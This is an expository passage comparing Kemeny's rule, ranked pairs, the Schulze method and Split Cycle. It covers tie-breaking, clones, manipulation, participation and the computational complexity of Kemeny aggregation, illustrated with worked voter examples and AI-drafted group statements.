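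Tideman originally proposed trying every order of the equal majorities and declaring a tie among all the options that win under at least one order. Here B and C would tie. He conjectured that ranked pairs with this treatment of ties would always resist clones. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, as voters might have ranked Michelle and Charlotte. Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven options, in which ten majorities have the same margin. One option wins under some orders of those majorities, but under none after one of two clones drops out.

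Their remedy is to let one voter's ballot decide the order. We write each tied pair with that voter's preferred option first, then sort the pairs as in a dictionary, using the voter's ranking as the alphabet. If the chosen voter submitted ACBD, the pair AB comes before BD, so we lock A over B and C wins. If the voter submitted BCDA, BD comes before BA, and B wins. This restores the protection against clones, but it gives one voter more influence than the others, unless a lottery chooses that voter.

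Breaking ties by a fixed order of the options would avoid singling out a voter. But as Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) point out in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, this compromises neutrality, because it can favor some options before anyone votes.

CIVS offers a version of ranked pairs that needs neither a lottery nor a chosen voter. This version keeps a majority unless that majority would close a cycle with strictly larger ones, so equal majorities can't exclude each other. With the changed ballots, it keeps A over B, B over D, C over D and D over A. It rejects A over C and B over C because each would close a cycle with larger majorities. No majority it keeps goes against C, so C wins outright. CIVS prefers to avoid randomness because whoever controls the draw could repeat it until a favored option wins.

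### Ballots that leave options out

When every voter ranks every option, a larger margin always means more votes on the winning side. With 19 complete ballots, for example, a margin of 5 means a 12–7 result. This no longer holds if voters can leave options unranked. Schulze treats unranked options as tied at the bottom of the ballot, so the voter takes no side between them. One can then measure a majority by its margin or by its winning votes, the number of voters on the winning side.

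The choice can change the winner. Suppose seven of 19 voters rank only X, eight submit YZX and four submit ZXY.

| Majority | Tally | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over X | 12–7 | 5 | 12 |
| Y over Z | 8–4 | 4 | 8 |
| X over Y | 11–8 | 3 | 11 |

The majority for X over Y is the weakest by margin. Dropping it gives the ranking YZX, so Y wins. The majority for Y over Z is the weakest by winning votes, and dropping it gives ZXY, so Z wins. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method agree under either measure.

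The argument for winning votes is that overruling Y over Z goes against only eight voters, while overruling X over Y goes against 11. The argument for margins is that a blank should not count against a majority. If the seven voters who ranked only X had also ranked Y and Z, splitting as evenly as possible, four for Y and three for Z, then Y would beat Z 12–7. X over Y would then be the weakest majority by both measures, and Y would win. So under winning votes, voters who are indifferent between Y and Z can affect the result differently from voters who split almost evenly between them.

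Schulze regards margins and ratios as the most intuitive measures of a majority's strength but defines the method to work with any of several measures. Tideman's ranked pairs uses margins, and the variants on CIVS use winning votes. When ballots may be incomplete, the name of a rule therefore doesn't fully specify it, and two people can both run "ranked pairs" on the same ballots and announce different winners.

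### Split Cycle

A newer rule, Split Cycle, shows what ranked pairs and the Schulze method have in common. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) defines it in two steps. The first step finds the majority or majorities with the smallest margin in each cycle. The second discards all of these at once and counts every remaining majority as a defeat. The winners are the options that no other option defeats.

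In the 19-voter example, the weakest majority in the four-option cycle is B over C, and the weakest in the two shorter cycles are A over B and A over C. Split Cycle discards these three, leaving B over D, C over D and D over A. No remaining majority defeats B or C, so Split Cycle returns both.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a cycle makes the group's preferences incoherent, so an option should need more than a bare majority to defeat another. *Split Cycle* (2020) adds that the incoherence should raise this threshold only by a limited amount. The larger majorities may be consistent once we ignore the smaller ones, and in that case there is no reason to declare every option in the cycle tied.

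Equivalently, X defeats Y under Split Cycle if X's margin over Y is larger than the strength of every chain from Y back to X. The Schulze method must then also rank X above Y, because the direct arrow alone is stronger than any chain back. Ranked pairs must do so too, because it could reject the majority for X over Y only if it had already locked a chain from Y to X in which every margin was at least as large. Both rules therefore always choose a winner that Split Cycle leaves undefeated. They differ in how they choose among the undefeated options, and here ranked pairs chooses B and the Schulze method chooses C.

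Kemeny's rule gives no such guarantee. It elects A even though D defeats A by 7 and the strongest chain from A back to D has a strength of only 5. This is the best argument against A in the example. Defenders of A can reply that Kemeny's ranking contradicts 50 of the voters' judgments in total and the best ranking with D above A contradicts 51, but that is a difference of only one.

Split Cycle leaves both B and C in contention, so a group that must adopt one policy still needs a way to choose between them. It could follow the direct majority, which favors B by 10–9, or hold a lottery.

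### Who uses the Schulze method

The Schulze method is relatively new, but many organizations have adopted it. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, adopted it in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it to elect members of its board in 2008, 2009 and 2011. The Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany adopted it in 2009 and 2010, and the Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016. Other users include the Python Software Foundation and Kubernetes, a large open-source software project.

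As of October 2026, Schulze counts more than 200 organizations that use his method, with over four million members in total. The number of people who have voted with it is probably much smaller, because the list includes organizations that use the method only for particular tasks or only because it is built into software they have chosen. The ACM and the IEEE, professional bodies for computing and engineering, have almost 600,000 members between them, but they are listed mainly because they use the method in reviewing conference papers. The software on the list includes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree.

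## What each rule guarantees when ballots, options or voters change

There are reasonable arguments for each of the three winners in the 19-voter example, so we can't choose a rule from that election alone. Theorists also compare rules by how changes to an election affect its result, for instance when someone withdraws an option, adds a copy of one, joins the vote or misreports a ballot.

| Condition | What it requires | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Schulze |
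|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | The winner belongs to the Smith set | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto | If every voter prefers X to Y, the consensus ranking puts X above Y | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | Moving the winner up a ballot, with no other change, never makes it lose | yes | yes | yes |
| Clone independence | Adding or removing a clone never moves the win into or out of its group of clones, or between other options | no | yes | yes |
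| LIIA | Removing the first or last option of the consensus ranking leaves the order of the rest unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| Reinforcement for rankings | Two groups with the same consensus ranking keep it when they pool their ballots | yes | no | no |
| Reinforcement for winners | Two groups with the same winner keep it when they pool their ballots | no | no | no |
| Participation | No voter gets a worse winner by voting honestly than by staying home | no | no | no |

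The entries for ranked pairs assume that no two margins are equal, or that one voter's ballot breaks the ties.

### What all three rules guarantee

All three rules elect a member of the Smith set. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) notes that they also keep the same winner when an option outside the set is removed. Adding options that lose to every member of the set therefore does not change the winner.

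All three rules satisfy the Pareto condition, so if every voter ranks X above Y, the group ranking does too. A unanimous preference has the largest possible margin. Ranked pairs locks every unanimous preference because they all agree with every ballot and so can't form a cycle. Under the Schulze method, the direct arrow from X to Y is stronger than any chain from Y back to X. Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking with Y above X can't have the fewest disagreements, because swapping X and Y would bring it closer to every ballot.

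Kemeny's rule and the Schulze method are monotonic, meaning that moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, lacks this property. Under Kemeny's rule, moving the winner past another option on one ballot removes one disagreement from every ranking that begins with the winner and at most one from any other ranking. Under the Schulze method, the same move can only strengthen the chains that start from the winner and weaken the chains that lead to it. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) attributes the method's popularity partly to its many guarantees, including monotonicity.

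### Removing an option

Suppose the AI serving the 19 voters learns after the vote that option A is illegal. The Schulze ranking was CBDA, and removing A changes the winner from C to B, even though A was last. C had ranked above B only because of a chain that ran through D and A, and removing A breaks that chain. B beats both remaining options, C and D, so the Schulze method now elects it.

Kemeny and ranked pairs both satisfy local independence (LIIA), which means that deleting the first or last option in the ranking doesn't change the order of the rest. Suppose we delete the last option from a Kemeny ranking, and some other order of the remaining options has fewer disagreements with the voters. Adding the deleted option back at the bottom of that order would then give a better full ranking than the Kemeny ranking, which is impossible. The same argument works for the first option. For ranked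 pairs, Zavist and Tideman's test justifies each overruled majority by a chain that runs down the ranking from one option to the other. The chain includes only those two options and options ranked between them, so deleting the first or last option in the ranking doesn't break the chain for any remaining pair.

Repeating the deletion extends the guarantee to any block of neighboring options. Lederer uses this version, called local agenda consistency, and gives the intuitive reason for it, which is that if the voters preferred a different order for the block, we could rearrange it without moving any other option.

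This is useful to an AI that may have to fall back on the second-ranked option. If the winner under Kemeny's rule or ranked pairs proves impossible, the next option in the ranking is the one the rule would have elected from the rest. The Schulze method doesn't guarantee this, so an AI that uses it should run it again on the remaining options.

LIIA does not cover options in the middle of the ranking, however. Removing any one option from the 19-voter example leaves three options, and all the rules then give the same result. The table shows whether each rule's original winner still wins.

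| Option removed | Ranking of the rest | Kemeny's winner, A | Ranked pairs' winner, B | Schulze's winner, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BCD | – | still wins | loses |
| B | CDA | loses | – | still wins |
| C | BDA | loses | still wins | – |
| D | ABC | still wins | loses | loses |

Kemeny's winner would lose if either B or C withdrew, even though Kemeny's rule satisfies LIIA. The ranked pairs winner is the safest of the three here because it would lose only if D withdrew.

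Delemazure's data suggest that such reversals are uncommon in practice. One dataset, from the training of the Habermas Machine, the AI system that drafts group statements, contains 2,581 profiles in which five people ranked four statements. In 95% of these profiles, removing any single losing statement would not have changed the winner under ranked pairs. The figure was 78% for Borda's rule and 74% for plurality voting, which counts only first places. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, the figure for ranked pairs was 98%. Delemazure did not test Kemeny's rule or the Schulze method.

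### Duplicating an option

Suppose 15 voters rank three options, with six ballots ABC, four BCA and five CAB. A beats B by 7, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 3. All three rules overrule the smallest majority, so the ranking is ABC and A wins.

Suppose someone adds a copy of A, called A′, and every voter ranks it just below A. A′ then has the same margins as A against B and C. Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking with A and A′ on top now overrules two majorities of 3, one for C over A and one for C over A′, for a total of 6. The ranking CAA′B overrules only the majority of 5 for B over C. This is the lower total, so C wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C.

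Someone who wanted B to win could instead add two copies of C. Keeping A first would then overrule three majorities of 3, one for each version of C over A, for a total of 9. Ranking B first, then the three versions of C, then A would overrule a total of only 7. Whoever writes the options can therefore make A, B or C win without changing any voter's mind.

Kemeny's rule is vulnerable to copies because it sums margins, and each copy adds another one. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method compare margins without adding them. A copy creates more arrows in the margin graph, but the new arrows are the same size as the old ones. In the example, ranked pairs locks A over A′ at 15, then A and A′ over B at 7, then B over C at 5, and rejects both majorities of 3. The Schulze method also still elects A, because A's strongest chain to C has strength 5 and C's strongest chain to A has strength 3.

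Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, point out that copies of an option are much easier to add when people vote on drafts of a text or on AI outputs than in a political election, where each new candidate has to be a person willing to run. Anyone can reword a draft slightly and submit it again. Similarly, a developer can enter a second, barely altered version of a model in a public ranking of AI models.

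Repetition can also happen without any intent to manipulate, because a language model that writes four statements from the same set of opinions is likely to write some that are nearly identical. In the Habermas Machine data, Delemazure found a pair of exact clones in 36.5% of the profiles, compared with 17.3% in randomly generated profiles of the same size. This makes Kemeny's failure to ignore clones more serious for an AI that drafts its own options than for a town council, even if one accepts the objection that ignoring them can favor fringe statements.

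### Choosing among the copies

Clone independence determines which group of clones wins, but not which member of the group should win. Berker and colleagues give an example with 15 voters, of whom six submit BCAD, five DCBA, two ADBC and two ADCB. B and C are clones. Each beats A by 7 votes, A beats D by 5, and D beats each of them by 3. If we treat B and C as a single option, that option wins. Voters prefer B to C by 8 to 7.

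The Schulze method still declares a tie between B and C. The chain from B through A and D to C has a strength of 3, and so does the chain from C through A and D to B. Both are stronger than B's direct majority of one vote over C, so that majority doesn't affect the result. Ranked pairs locks B over C as its last step and elects B alone.

Berker and colleagues use a stricter condition, composition consistency, to separate such cases. A rule meets this condition if applying it to all the options gives the same result as merging each group of clones into one option, applying the rule, and then applying it again within the winning group. They prove that every composition-consistent rule is clone independent. The Schulze method and Split Cycle fail the stricter condition. Ranked pairs satisfies it if one fixed voter's ballot breaks the ties. To avoid favoring that voter, one can let each voter's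 ballot break the ties in turn and declare all the resulting winners tied. This version keeps clone independence but loses composition consistency.

When the rule has to return full rankings, Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency always conflicts with treating voters equally. For example, suppose one voter submits ABC and another submits CBA. Every pair is tied, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must return both orders of any two options. A and B are clones, and merging them first gives ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA as the tied results. B and C are also clones, but merging them first gives ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA, and the rule can't return both sets. The problem depends on exact ties, and Berker and colleagues note that an odd number of voters avoids it.

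They also describe a way to make any rule that treats options alike composition-consistent when it only has to pick winners. A program finds all the groups of clones, including groups within groups, and applies the rule to the largest groups first and then within whichever group wins. In the example with A′, the modified Kemeny rule merges A and A′, elects the pair, and then picks A over A′. It still elects Condorcet winners but can lose monotonicity, because moving the winner up a ballot may break up a group of clones.

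Berker and colleagues also consider the people who propose options, assuming that each would rather see a clone of their own option win than an unrelated one. Under a clone-independent rule, none of them gains by withdrawing. They might still withdraw if they don't trust the rule, just as American parties hold primaries even before elections whose rules make vote splitting harmless. A composition-consistent rule allows a simpler procedure, which first picks the winning group of clones and then asks the proposers in that group whether they want to stand. By then, standing obviously can't hurt the group.

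### Copies that are not exact

These guarantees apply only when every voter ranks the copies next to each other. In the example with A′, suppose one of the five CAA′B voters submits CABA′ instead. A and A′ are then no longer clones, so the modified version of Kemeny's rule has nothing to merge and elects C, as the ordinary version does.

Delemazure asks whether clone independence holds at least approximately when nearly all voters rank two options side by side. The natural requirement is that if one of the two wins and then drops out, the other should win. No rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can meet this requirement. Suppose 500 voters submit ABC, 500 submit CBA and one submits ACB. B and C are exact clones, and only one of the 1,001 voters ranks another option between A and B. If A wins, B should win once A withdraws, but C beats B 501–500. If B wins, C should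 win once B withdraws, but A beats C 501–500. If C wins, B should win once C withdraws, but A beats B 501–500.

A weaker requirement is that we can remove at least one of the two near-copies without moving the win into or out of the pair. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also fail this when there are four or more options, however few voters rank another option between the two. One of Delemazure's constructions, with 1,300 voters, has 644 ballots DABC, 637 CABD, ten BCAD, four DCAB, three CADB and two ABDC. A and B are near-copies, since only 1% of the voters rank anything between them. Both rules elect A, but D wins if A is removed and C wins if B is removed, so removing either one moves the win out of the pair.

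Delemazure built that profile to be difficult, and the rules do better on real ballots. In the Habermas Machine data, when a single voter in five had separated two statements, removing one of them left the result effectively unchanged in 83% of cases under ranked pairs, 73% under plurality voting and 71% under Borda's rule. In 96% of cases, at least one of the two statements could be removed without effectively changing the ranked pairs result. Delemazure expects the Schulze method to behave much like ranked pairs.

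All three rules meet the weaker requirement when the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three options. An AI that drafts the options should still check them for near-duplicates before the vote rather than rely on the rule to cancel their effect.

### Pooling two groups

Of the three rules, only Kemeny's has reinforcement for rankings, and the Young–Levenglick theorem implies that the other two lack it. A second panel of 19 voters shows how badly ranked pairs can fail reinforcement. Six voters submit ABCD, six DBCA, three DCAB, three CABD and one BCDA. B beats C by 7, C beats A by 7 and A beats B by 5, while B beats D, C beats D and D beats A by 1 each. Ranked pairs rejects only the majority for A over B and returns BCDA, the same ranking it returned for the original 19 voters.

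When we pool the 38 ballots, A's margins over B add up to 10, the largest margin in the combined profile, so ranked pairs locks A over B first. In each panel, a stronger chain had blocked that majority, but the chain ran through D in one panel and through C in the other, so the two chains don't reinforce each other. The pooled result is either ABCD or DABC, depending on how we break a tie among three margins of 8, so B can't win even though both panels put B first and agreed on the entire ranking.

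When Kemeny's rule gives two groups the same full ranking, it also gives that ranking for their combined ballots. Combining the ballots can change the winner if the groups agree only on who wins, as happened when nine voters joined the original 19.

### Adding a voter

A rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gets a worse winner by voting honestly than by staying home. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that no completion rule can satisfy it when there are at least four options and 25 voters. Theorists call this failure the no-show paradox.

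Under Kemeny's rule, a voter can get a better result by staying home, and this can happen with four voters. Suppose they submit ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. These four rankings tie for first, so any option could win. If the tie-break picks ABCD, then A wins, which is the second voter's last choice. Had that voter stayed home, DABC would have been the only Kemeny ranking, and D, the voter's third choice, would have won. The same problem arises however the tie is broken, because every option is last on one of the four ballots.

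In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) found the exact number of voters at which Moulin's theorem begins to hold. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. They wrote a formula that has a solution only if some completion rule satisfies participation for four options and a given number of voters. The formula has no solution for 12 voters, and they turned the solver's output into a proof that a person can check. For 11 voters, the solver found a rule that satisfies participation and agrees with minimax in 99.8% of cases.

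A committee of up to 11 people with four options could therefore avoid the paradox, but only by using a rule that a computer constructed for the purpose. With three options there is no conflict, because Moulin showed that minimax, with ties broken alphabetically, then satisfies participation. Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs elect the same options as minimax when there are three options.

In a stronger form of the paradox, adding voters who all rank an option first causes it to lose. Ding and colleagues count avoiding this among the main advantages of Split Cycle. They also consider a related condition, that if Y does not defeat X, adding a voter who prefers X to Y should not cause Y to defeat X. Split Cycle meets this condition, but ranked pairs and the Schulze method do not.

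Kemeny's rule does satisfy a version of participation for rankings. When a voter joins, the consensus ranking never moves further from that voter's ballot in Kendall tau distance. The old ranking had the fewest disagreements with the other voters, so a new ranking can replace it only by agreeing better with the newcomer. In the four-voter example, the second voter's ballot changes the result from DABC, at distance 4 from BCDA, to ABCD, at distance 3. The new ranking is closer to the ballot even though the winner changes from D, the voter's third choice, to A, their last. As with reinforcement, the guarantee covers the ranking as a whole but not the winner.

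### Misreporting a ballot

Voters can also lie about their rankings to try to get a result they prefer. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that such lies can succeed under every reasonable rule that picks a single winner without using chance. In the 19-voter example, lying can succeed under each of the three rules.

| Rule | Who lies | True ballot | False ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
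| Kemeny | one voter | BDAC | BDCA | B instead of A |
| Ranked pairs | two voters together | ACBD | ACDB | C instead of B |
| Schulze | one voter | BCDA | BDAC | B instead of C |

In each case the liars prefer the new winner. The lie against Kemeny's rule is particularly easy. The voter moves A from third place to last, which lowers A's margin over C from 3 to 1. The majority margins that BCDA contradicts then total 6, while those that ABCD contradicts still total 7, so the voter's favorite, B, wins.

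Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, show that returning a whole ranking does not protect a rule from manipulation, even though a lie that improves one part of the ranking may damage another. They assume that each voter wants the result to be as close as possible to their true ranking in Kemeny distance (also called Kendall tau distance). A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever bring the result closer to their true ranking by submitting a different one.

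Their example for Kemeny's rule has five voters, who submit ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The Kemeny ranking is DABC, at distance 4 from the fourth voter's ballot, BCDA. If that voter submits CBDA instead, CDAB, ACDB and DACB tie. A tie-break that favors C selects CDAB, which is at distance 3 from the voter's true ranking. The other two are at distance 5, so a different tie-break would leave the voter worse off than an honest ballot. In the 19-voter example, the lie against Kemeny's rule moves the result from distance 3 to distance 2 without needing a tie-break.

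A rule is majority consistent if, whenever the majorities already form a ranking, it returns that ranking. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all meet this condition. Eberl and Lederer prove, in one of two impossibility theorems, that no strategyproof rule can meet it when there are at least four options and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. For exactly four options, a computer search extended the result to those cases and down to three voters. The theorem therefore covers our group of 19, whichever of the three rules it uses.

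The other theorem replaces majority consistency with two weaker conditions. The rule must treat all voters equally and satisfy Pareto. No strategyproof rule meets both conditions if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or exactly four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Some restriction on these numbers is necessary, because a computer search found strategyproof rules that meet both conditions for four options and three or five voters. For odd electorates with at least five options, Eberl and Lederer get the same impossibility by strengthening Pareto slightly so that it also applies when all voters but one agree.

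A SAT solver proved the smallest cases of the second theorem. With five options and two voters, there are 14,400 possible profiles and 120 possible results for each profile, so the formula has more than 59 million clauses. The solver showed in under a minute that it has no solution. Eberl and Lederer extracted a written proof of this case, but it is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. They therefore also formalized the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules.

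A rule might still be acceptable if lying never gained anyone much. Eberl and Lederer measure the gain by counting the pairs of options on which the result agrees with a voter's true ranking. Their incentive ratio is the largest possible ratio of the count after a lie to the count after an honest vote. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and the incentive ratio of Kemeny's rule is at most this number and at least this number minus *m*. With ten options, the ratio is between 35 and 45, so a voter who agrees with the honest result on only one pair can sometimes raise that to at least 35 of the 45 pairs by lying. For Borda's rule, the ratio is infinite.

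These are worst cases, with no limit on the number of voters or on how the others vote. The liar in the 19-voter example goes from three pairs to four, a ratio of about 1.3. Eberl and Lederer do not calculate the ratio for ranked pairs or the Schulze method, so it is no reason to prefer either of them to Kemeny's rule.

### What Kemeny's rule still prevents

Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed a weaker condition, betweenness strategyproofness, and showed that Kemeny's rule meets it for any number of options. The condition requires only that no voter can get an unambiguously better ranking by lying. A ranking is unambiguously better if it agrees with the voter on every pair where the honest result did, and on at least one more.

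This is because such an improvement would have to reorder some pairs, all in the liar's favor. The honest ballot already supports the new ranking on every one of those pairs, so if the new ranking still loses to the old one, no other ballot from that voter could make it win.

The lie in the 19-voter example is consistent with this. The voter's true ranking is BDAC, the honest result is ABCD, and the lie changes the result to BCDA. The voter gains B over A and D over A but loses A over C, which was in both the true ranking and the honest result. A voter who cared a great deal about the order of A and C would regret the lie.

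How reassuring this is depends on what the AI does with the result. If it acts on the whole ranking, a voter has to weigh gains on some pairs against losses on others. If it acts only on the winner, the voter who lied has replaced their third choice with their first. The lie against the Schulze method makes the voter's favorite win but moves the consensus ranking from distance 1 to distance 2, so a voter who cared about the whole ranking would have no reason to tell it.

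### Whether computational difficulty protects

Even if every rule can be manipulated, a group might prefer one under which a successful lie is hard to find. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2013) reports the findings of David Parkes and Lirong Xia, who compared ranked pairs with the Schulze method on this basis. Under ranked pairs, every attack Parkes and Xia considered was NP-hard, including lying, bribing voters, and adding or removing options or voters. This means that no fast general method exists for any of these attacks unless P equals NP. Under the Schulze method, a single liar can quickly find a successful false ballot if one exists. Parkes and Xia concluded that there was good support for using ranked pairs in practice.

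Gaspers and colleagues then showed that manipulating the Schulze method is just as easy for coalitions. A fast algorithm determines whether any given number of voters can make their preferred option win by lying, and they can all submit the same false ballot. While votes are still coming in, the same algorithm can determine whether the missing ballots could change the winner, so an organizer knows when to stop collecting them.

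The advantage of ranked pairs disappears when there are few options. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that, under both rules, the difficulty of all these attacks comes from the number of options, not the number of voters. Their method lists every pattern of majorities that would make an option win, then checks whether the attack can produce one of them. The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of options but does not depend on how many people vote.

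Computational hardness therefore doesn't protect a group choosing among four statements from dishonest voting. A voter has only 23 false ballots to try, and an AI assistant could test them all at once. Lying is difficult mainly because the right lie depends on the other ballots. Each lie in the 19-voter example depends on a difference of one or two votes, so someone who misjudged the other voters could easily gain nothing or do harm. An AI that collects preferences can maintain this difficulty by keeping the ballots secret until voting closes.

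Computational hardness can also make it harder to check that a result is robust. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, study elections in which each party nominates one of its possible candidates, much as several drafting teams might each submit one version of a proposal. They ask whether a given nominee would win whatever the other parties did. A fast algorithm answers this under Borda's rule and minimax, but under ranked pairs the question is coNP-complete even with 12 voters and at most two possible nominees per party, so there is probably no fast general method. With only a few parties, one can still try every combination of nominees.

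## What each rule costs to compute and to check

With four options, applying Kemeny's rule means comparing 24 rankings. With 20 options there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that examined a billion every second would need 77 years. Better methods skip most of that work for many sets of ballots, but probably no method can do so for all of them. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method remain practical with far more options.

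### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Going through all rankings is not fast in this sense, since adding a 21st option multiplies the number of rankings by 21.

If we ask whether any ranking has at most 50 disagreements with the ballots, a single such ranking proves that the answer is yes, because anyone can count its disagreements. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions like this one, where every yes answer has evidence that a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, but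 the question (P versus NP) is still open.

A reduction proves that a new problem is hard by translating every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known hard problem quickly too.

### Turning a graph into ballots

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute by reducing the feedback arc set problem to it. That problem is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. Kemeny's rule solves the same problem on margin graphs, so they only had to show that ballots can produce any graph.

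*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) describes the construction, which David McGarvey published in 1953. For each arrow from X to Y, we add two voters. One ranks X first and Y second, then the other options in alphabetical order. The other ranks those other options first, in reverse alphabetical order, then X and then Y. Both voters prefer X to Y and they disagree about every other pair, so their ballots add 2 to the margin of X over Y and leave every other margin unchanged. After we do this for every arrow, each arrow that a ranking reverses adds 2 to its total number of disagreements with the ballots, so the Kemeny ranking reverses as few arrows as possible.

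This produces only even margins. For odd margins, we start with one extra voter, whose ballot gives every pair a margin of 1, and then adjust the margins in steps of 2. For example, to rebuild the margin graph of the 19-voter profile, we start with a single ABCD ballot and add four pairs of voters for D over A, three for B over D, two each for A over B and C over D, and one for A over C. These 25 voters have the same margins as the original 19, so all three rules give the same results for both profiles. Bernard Debord showed in 1987 that ballots can produce any margin graph whose margins are all even or all odd.

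### How few voters make the problem hard

The construction needs two voters for every arrow, so it leaves open whether Kemeny's rule is easy for a small committee that ranks many options. This matters for AI systems that combine a few long rankings, such as those from several search engines or models. A small committee can't produce every pattern of majorities. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options but not every pattern on eight.

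Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with one or two voters. If two voters disagree about a pair, either order contradicts exactly one of them, so any ranking that keeps the order of every pair they agree on is a Kemeny ranking, including each voter's own ballot.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for four voters and for every larger even number. Peters gives a simple reason why four are enough. Inserting a new option in the middle of every arrow of a graph doesn't change the smallest number of arrows we must reverse to remove all cycles, and four voters can always produce the resulting graph.

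Hardness took longer to prove for odd numbers of voters. With an odd number, no pair can tie, so the margin graph has an arrow between every two options, and the reduction can't leave pairs unconnected. Theorists proved only in 2006 that feedback arc set remains NP-hard for such graphs, called tournaments. Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven voters can produce the tournaments in one of those proofs. This established hardness for seven voters and for every larger odd number, because adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots changes no margin. Only three and five voters remained unresolved.

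Peters settled both in July 2026 by proving the problem NP-complete for three voters. The proof is a reduction from MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into a left and a right side so that as many links as possible run between the sides.

- Each point becomes six large blocks of options, which we can number 1 to 6. A block beats every block with a higher number, except that 4 beats 1, 5 beats 2 and 6 beats 3. Any order of the blocks must overrule at least three of these majorities, and only two orders overrule exactly three, 123456 and 415263. The first order represents the left side and the second the right side. The blocks are so large that using any other order for even one point would cost more than everything else could save.
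- Each link becomes two more options. One of them has a cheap position in the ranking if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other has one if at least one end is on the right. Both get a cheap position only when the link runs between the sides, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements also gives the best division.
- Three ballots produce all these majorities. Within each group of six blocks, they rank the blocks 156234, 246135 and 345126, and every majority is 2–1.

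An AI model found this reduction. Peters had been asking language models about the five-voter case for some time, with little success, before OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved it after working alone for about six hours and 45 minutes. Its construction was complicated, using 26 options where the final version has six blocks. Given that result and some notes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Sol Ultra found a reduction for three voters in roughly four more hours. Peters's mathematical contribution was mainly to simplify the proof. He also had the reduction's correctness formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so confidence in the result doesn't depend on trusting the model.

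Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, also by a reduction from MAX CUT. The problem stays NP-complete even if every two of the three ballots are the same distance apart and that distance is as large as possible.

### When large majorities make it easy

Madarasi also showed that the difficulty disappears only when every majority must include more than two-thirds of the voters. The majorities then form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking. If the required share is two-thirds or less, the problem is NP-complete for every fixed number of voters from three up.

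Two-thirds is the limit because a ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle of three options. The sizes of the three majorities therefore add up to at most twice the number of voters, so they can't all be more than two-thirds of the voters. Longer cycles don't need a separate argument, since a tournament with any cycle also has a cycle of three.

With 19 voters, the majorities can't form a cycle if each of them has at least 13 voters, but a cycle is still possible if the minimum is 12. A group can check this condition quickly, and if it holds, ranked pairs and the Schulze method return the same ranking as Kemeny's rule. The 19-voter example doesn't meet the condition, because only the majorities for B over D and D over A reach 13.

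### Finding a ranking, naming a winner, checking a claim

A group may want an AI to find a Kemeny ranking, identify the winning option, or check whether a proposed ranking is correct. Finding the ranking is NP-hard, and the other two tasks are hard in different ways.

To show that A wins, we must show that no ranking with another option on top has fewer disagreements than the best ranking with A on top. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that naming the winner is complete for a class called parallel access to NP. The class covers problems that can be solved with a machine that instantly answers any NP question but takes all the questions in a single batch, so that no question can depend on an earlier answer. "Complete" means that naming a Kemeny winner is as hard as any problem in the class. In the 19-voter example, we would ask, for every total from 0 to 114,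 whether any ranking has at most that many disagreements, and whether any ranking that starts with A does. The lowest total with a yes answer is 50 in both cases, so A wins. For rankings that start with B, it is 51. Madarasi showed that naming the winner is this hard even with three voters, and that it is equally hard to determine whether X stands above Y in some or in all of the Kemeny rankings.

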